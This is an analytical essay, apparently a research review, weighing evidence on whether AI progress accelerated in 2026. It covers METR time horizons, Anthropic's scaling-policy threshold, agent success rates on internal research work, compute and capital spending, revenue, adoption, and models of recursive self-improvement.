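Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but attributes much of the gain to the company catching up after falling behind. Epoch's records partly support this. Anthropic held the record in March 2024, when METR's baseline begins. OpenAI's models held it in December 2024 and December 2025, and Anthropic held it again in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. A company that falls behind and then retakes the lead will show slow growth followed by fast growth, even if the best models overall improve at a constant rate. Copying methods that rivals have shown to work is also easier than discovering them.

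METR's own calculation also showed less acceleration, 1.4 times rather than 1.9, when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two interpretations. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' inflated scores would make the earlier trend look too steep and the acceleration too small. METR also acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

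METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier one because of models that finished training after Anthropic had regained the record among released models. Catching up with competitors can't explain gains made after a company takes the lead, so some of the acceleration is probably real. But OpenAI also has unreleased models, and GPT-6 Astra took the record in September, so nobody outside the two companies knows which was ahead in October.

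The 1.4 figure is better than 1.9 for claims about AI as a whole, because one company's changing position affects it less. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, it would have sped up progress by about a third. But METR's 80 per cent estimate is for Anthropic alone, and the share could be quite different elsewhere.

### Anthropic's threshold and its public statements

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting it. First, capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, AI must plausibly be the cause of the acceleration, rather than more compute or other inputs.

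Anthropic's public estimates have risen over the year. Its February risk report argued that models automating research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It criticised the size and wording of a staff survey and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

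In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It said it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate of the speedup at just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup was above 2 times. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators.

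In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration that was occurring, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

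Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, which a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's figures make that plausible but don't establish it. METR compares recent progress with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's rule refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the baseline was unusually slow, as METR suspects it may have been, progress could be twice as fast as the baseline and still below the threshold. The estimate that AI alone raised the pace by 1.7 times doesn't settle the question either, since the second condition requires only that AI plausibly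 explain the acceleration.

The planned share sale is a reason to be careful with all of these statements. KSL reported that it could be the largest initial public offering ever, and investors may pay more for a company whose models help to build better models. But the public version of Anthropic's August report suggested less acceleration than the private version, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a company exaggerating for investors. Companies must also disclose serious risks in share filings, so they have reason to mention a threshold even if they are unsure they will cross it.

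Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood against the threshold.

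### Success rates on real work

OpenAI has published much more detail about how well its agents do on ordinary research work. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in its measures of activity.

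OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second report from 18 November, gives the success rates below. The last two rows are rough estimates calculated from those rates. They use the same S-curve that METR fits to its own tasks and treat every task in a group as having the group's middle length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
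| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Agents' success varied greatly by type of work. They completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 per cent of those to launch training runs, and 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

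Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. His 80 per cent horizons for real work are 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's time horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, or 41 times as long.

Much of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, while company tasks belong to researchers who know their own code. Naam says METR had estimated that this makes up to a tenfold difference. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to factors of 3.3 and 4.1. The lengths of real tasks are also less certain. OpenAI estimates the human time, because a company has little reason to ask a person to repeat a job that an agent has already done, whereas METR measured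 many of its times directly.

Some real tasks are also ambiguous or impossible, or fail because a tool breaks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But an 80 per cent horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. In the rough calculation above, if one task in ten was impossible for any model, however short the task, the October horizon on the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If one in five was impossible, it would be 44 minutes. That horizon is still far below nine hours, but impossible tasks at that rate, together with a large difference in familiarity, could account for most of the gap.

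A constant gap would also matter less than it seems. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work doubled every four months, it would reach the current benchmark-based figure in about 20 months.

More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. The table supports this, as the 80 per cent horizon barely changed between March and October. But the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the trend on METR's tasks. Agents seem to be getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Two groups of tasks aren't enough to establish this, especially since the 80 per cent figures fall well outside the range of task lengths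 used to calculate them. But the figures do show that whether the gap seems to be widening can depend heavily on which success rate one chooses.

OpenAI cautions that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the improvement, for example if its researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent. Such changes could also hide improvement. Suppose agents complete 60 per cent of routine tasks and 20 per cent of difficult ones, and 80 per cent of the tasks are routine. The overall success rate is 52 per cent. Better agents then complete 75 and 35 per cent, but researchers now give them as many difficult tasks as routine ones. The overall rate rises by only 3 points, to 55 per cent, although the agents have improved by 15 points on both kinds of task.

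A company could avoid the problem by testing each new model on the same sample of old tasks, or by reporting success separately for tasks of fixed difficulty. Google has published data for only one period, which can't show a trend. For now, the internal records are good evidence that agents fail at a large share of real research work, but weaker evidence that they are improving more slowly on that work than on benchmarks.

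### Measures of how much companies use AI

Agents' share of the work has grown faster than their success rate. Infobae reports that by October, OpenAI's researchers were each running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These figures show that researchers find agents useful, but the running time includes any runs that produced nothing of value.

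Figures on AI-written code also don't show whether total output has grown. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, by the company's own unaudited count. A share of 80 per cent could mean that Claude now writes 80 of every 100 lines engineers used to write, leaving total output unchanged, or that engineers still write 100 lines and Claude adds 400, making output five times as large.

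Anthropic also reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity instead of quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that an eightfold increase would still imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Demirer and colleagues found that very large increases in code led to much smaller increases in released software, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

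Anthropic's automation index is meant to cover research work more broadly. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't measure how much faster the work is going. If Claude finished that 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took people as long as before, the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise it.

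Some of Anthropic's tests measure results more directly. In one, Anthropic has each new model make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. This is a large improvement on a useful task, but the task has a clear numerical score, and AI was already improving fastest at that kind of work.

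### OpenAI's pretraining results

In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of results that bends much more sharply than Anthropic's index. The series tracks perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text or code it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower numbers mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A later model, which OpenAI says produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, scored 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the right token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

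In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of data from OpenAI's own code. The best fit is two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.80 would have taken five years at the earlier rate and would take less than nine months at the later one.

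The factor of seven is so large partly because earlier progress on this measure was very slow. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but through reasoning and other post-training, which perplexity doesn't measure. The steep fall in perplexity since February hasn't produced anything like a sevenfold acceleration on Epoch's index, where GPT-6 Astra was only about two points above the existing trend. OpenAI's pretraining has clearly sped up, but the sevenfold figure can't be applied to AI progress as a whole.

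The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. If the new method divided the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5 per cent higher, 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference equals more than two years of progress at the earlier rate, so it could make the period before 2026 look flatter than it was. It wouldn't explain the later fall unless the method changed again. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test data is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it. Results on a second set of data, preferably not from OpenAI's own code, would help show whether the shape is real.

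Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the series to propose perplexity as a basis for shared safety limits. OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Consistent with that explanation, the pretraining team for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people and said that AI had helped to implement them. OpenAI released the model in September, seven months after the steep fall began.

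Some of the team behind GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with important insights, and another said that his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, researchers working on later stages of training still credited all their ideas to people, and some complained that agents lacked judgement about what was worth trying. AI may therefore have begun helping to design new models by late 2026, but at OpenAI this help came too late to have started the acceleration.

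## Investment, revenue and adoption

OpenAI credits its faster pretraining mainly to years of investment in research and computing power. Investment is an input to AI, while revenue, user numbers and surveys of firms measure adoption. Investment and revenue overlap, because AI companies are large customers of the firms that build data centres. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Amazon books the payment as revenue, even if nobody outside the industry is using AI more.

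### Computing power

The compute used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). That is a fourfold to fivefold increase each year. Ability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so steady growth in compute should produce a straight line on Epoch's index. The index bent upward in 2024, so either compute growth sped up around then, which a 14-year average would hide, or something else contributed.

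Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Training runs can grow faster than this total only by using a larger share of it, which leaves a smaller share for running finished models.

OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, said it was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more calculations per watt, so computing grew more than these figures show.

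### Capital spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta own much of this equipment. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres, chips and other capital projects in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, by a count that Tom's Hardware reported. International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* describes the 2026 total as roughly three times what they spent in 2024, which implies about $240 billion that year.

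Leading technology companies raised their spending plans for 2026 during the year. In February, they intended to spend about $660 billion, according to Anews' *Major US tech shares see over $1 trillion wiped off this week* (2026). Some of the later increase covered higher prices for chips and memory rather than extra computing power. Meta cited higher component prices as a reason for raising one of its forecasts.

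Totals depend on which companies and costs they include. The $828 billion in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI but presumably also spends some of that money on rockets and satellites. Growth rates also depend on the accounting. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives $207 billion for the four companies in the third quarter, 1.8 times the $113 billion of a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle, counts spending on property and equipment, and finds a 2.2-fold rise, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion. Its 2025 figure is lower despite the extra company, so the two counts probably treat leased equipment differently.

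### Did the market fall change these plans?

The five companies PYMNTS counted spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The others have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, according to Business Standard, and Meta is considering $95 billion. The build-out increasingly depends on investors, who became much more doubtful in the autumn.

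The technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index reached a record on 6 October and briefly traded 20 per cent below it on 25 November. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about debt, inflation, proposed tariffs, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections, which investors expected to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. The seven largest technology stocks lost more than $4 trillion in the six weeks to about 21 November, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*.

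It is too early to tell whether the fall changed the largest companies' spending plans. They last set out those plans in late October, before the worst of the fall, and International Business Times Australia was still reporting the same figures on 21 November. Their next results are due around the end of January. As of October, Microsoft had trimmed its forecast, while Alphabet had raised its own and expected another significant increase in 2027. Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all intended to keep investing heavily. But in a Bank of America survey in November, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months.

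Smaller builders are under more pressure. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded almost 18 per cent in late November, a rate that would make new borrowing extremely expensive. UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity that the United States expected to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Because data centres take years to build, a cut made now might not slow the growth of computing power until 2028.

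Share prices are poor evidence of AI progress because they can change much more in a few days than the technology can. Anthropic's shares traded 11 per cent below their offer price on 25 November and 45 per cent above it nine days later, on 4 December, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

### Revenue

Investors' main doubt is whether enough customers will pay for AI. AI companies have not yet proved that enough will, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stock selloffs fuel fears Big Tech's best quarters are over* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are the best test because selling AI is their main business. They usually report revenue as a run rate, which is revenue from a recent period, often a single month, scaled up to a full year.

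| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2024 | $6 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | Press report; company said over $20 billion |
| OpenAI | End of February 2026 | Over $25 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | Nearly $50 billion | Documents for investors, reported by the press |
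| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Nearly $7 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | Early March 2026 | Over $19 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Over $30 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | About $65 billion | Unnamed source |
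| Anthropic | 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Company filing |

OpenAI has confirmed few of its 2026 figures. The February figure in The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* comes from The Information, and the August figure in Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* comes from Bloomberg. Forlini takes the November figure from the Wall Street Journal.

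Anthropic has been more open about its revenue. It confirmed the October 2025 figure to Reuters, according to Inc. Russia, and announced the April figure in a statement reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. The latest figure comes from a filing with the US markets regulator, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The March figure comes from Bloomberg's sources, cited in Small's *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (2026).

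Run rates can mislead. In September, several outlets put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had taken $40 billion from August and added the 70 per cent growth that OpenAI later told them about. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites a person familiar with the matter, who instead told CNBC that the higher figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's. The two companies count revenue differently, so comparing one company's figures over time is safer than comparing the two companies.

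OpenAI's revenue run rate did not grow between September and November, and was about 20 per cent below the company's expectations. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was partly to blame. OpenAI responded that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Two flat months are too few to establish a lasting slowdown, but they are not what one would expect if the company's growth were accelerating.

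Anthropic's filings for its share sale provide a better series because they give the revenue booked in each quarter. The figures below combine those in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The last column shows how many times larger revenue would be after a year of growth at that quarter's rate.

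| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | – | – |
| October–December 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% | 4.8 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 29 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 35 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6 |

Anthropic's revenue growth accelerated sharply in the first half of 2026, then fell back to its late-2025 pace. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* also reports the slowdown. Revenue rose by less in the third quarter than in the second, even in dollar terms. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

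Most of the growth came from Anthropic's existing customers. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue had grown about 13-fold over the previous 12 months. If the retention figure covers all customers, those who were paying a year earlier now provide about 70 per cent of revenue. Anthropic's sales can therefore grow quickly even if the number of firms using AI rises slowly.

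Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on much more growth. It has agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That half comes to more than $100 billion a year, above its run rate in October. To the cloud companies, these commitments look like demand for AI, but they will become real demand only if Anthropic's own customers keep spending more.

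### Users, and growth rates compared

OpenAI said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. By October 2025 it had more than 800 million. In August 2026 OpenAI claimed more than one billion across all its products, so the figure for ChatGPT alone may have been lower.

The table converts these and the earlier series to yearly growth factors. The factors are annualized where the two dates are not exactly a year apart.

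| Series | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four largest companies | – | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 3 | 3.2 | – |
| OpenAI's run rate | 3 | 3.6 | 2.5 (to November) |
| Anthropic's revenue | – | 12 | 13 (first nine months, on a year earlier) |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 (to August) |

The 2024 growth factor for OpenAI's run rate uses a 2023 figure of $2 billion, which Friar gave along with the computing figures. Capital spending has grown fast at an almost constant rate. Anthropic's yearly growth factors are also nearly equal, but its quarterly figures show a surge and a slowdown. User growth has slowed sharply, as it must when a service already reaches about an eighth of the world's population. But a weekly user count doesn't measure growth in how much each person uses AI.

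### Firms

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 5.4 per cent in February 2024 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. The bureau then changed the question to ask about AI in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered no to the first question but yes to the second.

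On the survey's new question, adoption rose from around 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, adoption would grow by about a third in a year, far more slowly than spending or revenue. Joining the old and new series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in a few months, but much of that jump came from the change in wording. The survey counts each business once, whatever its size, so it mostly reflects small firms and can miss heavy use by a few large ones.

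McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed flat at 37 per cent. This suggests that wider use has not yet brought profits to many more companies, though it doesn't show whether the firms that already benefited were benefiting more.

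Large companies still plan to spend more on AI. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73 per cent expected to increase it. But these executives have a stake in the technology, and they answered before the market fell.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, employment should be falling in the occupations whose tasks it does best, such as software development and customer service. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In the first version of the study, a year earlier, they found a gap of 13 per cent. Both versions use payroll records, which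 are more reliable than employers' answers to questions about AI.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. It opened in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but interest rates had also just risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Young programmers would have struggled to find work even without AI. The Stanford researchers compared occupations within the same firm, and they still found a gap when they excluded technology companies. That makes a general slump in technology a less likely explanation, though firms may have other reasons to hire fewer junior staff in exposed jobs.

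*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records of their pay and hours, and found almost no effect on either, even in occupations exposed to AI. The data end before coding agents became common, and an average for people already in work could miss a fall in hiring of beginners. The two studies can therefore both be right if AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career without yet changing the labour market as a whole.

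### China's figures

Chinese state media have continued to use language like Wang's. *A vision for AI development* (闫, 2026), an article in the magazine Beijing Review, says AI innovation "has entered an explosive phase". In support, it cites the figure Xi used for the core AI industry, more than 1 trillion yuan, and dates it to 2025. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) repeats the figure. Neither article explains which companies count as core or whether the figure measures sales or value added. Neither gives a comparable figure for an earlier year, so the number can't even establish how fast the industry is growing.

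The figures on users are more informative. Chen and Gu report more than 600 million users of generative AI in China. The official source, the China Internet Network Information Center, estimated 249 million at the end of 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million at the end of that year. The number doubled in six months, as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became famous, then grew by 17 per cent in the next six. "Explosive" fairly describes the growth in the first half of 2025, but growth slowed in the second half.

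Chen and Gu also report that more than 30 per cent of manufacturers "above designated size" have adopted AI. In Chinese industrial statistics, that phrase means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, so the figure leaves out small workshops. It can't be compared with the Census Bureau's 22 per cent, which covers all kinds of business, including very small ones. The article also doesn't define adoption, so a factory with a single quality-control camera might count as an adopter.

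China's daily token use grew about 1,400-fold between early 2024 and March 2026, but the growth slowed over that period. The National Data Administration put daily use at more than 30 trillion tokens at the end of June 2025, which implies growth of about 45-fold a year up to that point and eightfold a year over the following nine months. Even at the slower rate, token use was growing faster than almost anything else in AI.

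### The price of a fixed capability

Falling prices make revenue figures harder to interpret, because a company can sell far more AI without earning much more. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model able to reach a given score on each of several benchmarks. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold.

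However, customers pay for finished tasks, and newer models often use many more tokens per task. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a reasoning model uses 30 times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much.

The dispute about the cost of a task is partly about which tasks to track. For a fixed task, costs have sometimes fallen as steeply as token prices. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on the ARC Prize Foundation's first test, at a cost the foundation estimated at about $4,500 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent for $11.64 per task. But people don't keep giving AI the same tasks. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2026) argues from METR's data that the cost of the longest tasks models can do has been rising quickly. Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold in nine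 months at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which is consistent with Ord's view.

Rising costs for the longest tasks could slow adoption even while older capabilities become nearly free. An agent might be able to do a day's work but cost almost as much as an employee, especially when the cost of checking the result is included. There is little evidence on this so far, because few companies publish both what their agents cost and how often the agents succeed.

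### What slow adoption implies

Some sceptics treat slow adoption as evidence that claims about AI are overstated. They argue that if models could do hours of skilled work for a few dollars, firms would have good reason to use them, and more than 37 per cent would have noticed an effect on earnings. This is a strong objection to claims that AI is already transforming the economy, but a weaker one to claims about capability, because rules and procedures can delay the use of a good model. But slow adoption could also reflect weaknesses that benchmarks miss, such as the poor performance on messy work that METR found.

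The usual reply is that adoption always lags behind capability. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David showed that electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only a little over half in 1919. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they changed their layout so that each machine could have its own motor. This is good evidence that an important technology can spread slowly, but many unimportant ones do too, so the lag doesn't show that AI will have an effect similar to electricity's.

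The behaviour of the heaviest users is a better test. If AI is oversold, firms that have tried it seriously should cut back as they learn its limits, but if adoption is merely lagging, they should expand. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, which supports the second explanation. But many more large companies expanded their use of agents without any rise in the share of firms reporting a benefit to earnings. Some may be spending out of fear of falling behind. Renewals and budgets over the next year or two should give a clearer answer.

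Neither argument is much evidence for or against acceleration. If firms take two or three years to put a new capability to use, adoption in 2026 partly reflects the models of 2023 and 2024, and would look much the same whether or not progress had sped up since.

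## When AI progress would sustain its own acceleration

Rising investment can speed up AI progress only while companies keep raising it. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue after they stopped, because AI would supply the extra research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that something like this was bound to happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on each machine in turn building a better successor.

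Machines can keep building better machines without causing an explosion. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor builds one 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good needed the further premise that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

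### Diminishing returns to research

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary research, where better tools speed up discovery but the easy discoveries run out. Ord sets out the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly increase in *A* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to *L*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*). If *β* is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves each time technology doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that computer hardware, agriculture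 and drug development have all needed many more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

AI could escape this limit by doing the research itself. Suppose AI running on a fixed stock of chips does all the research, and *A* is how efficiently software uses those chips. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows if *λ* is smaller. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but not more intelligent.

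Estimates of the return to AI research, *λ*/*β*, fall on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI, while another study found 0.83 for computer chess. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. These 22 researchers, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as prominent academics, accept that the threshold for an explosion has not yet been reached.

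### From better algorithms to more research and back

That calculation assumes full automation, which no company has achieved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that also applies while people still do much of the work. Most of the paper's authors are academic economists, and the lead author works at METR.

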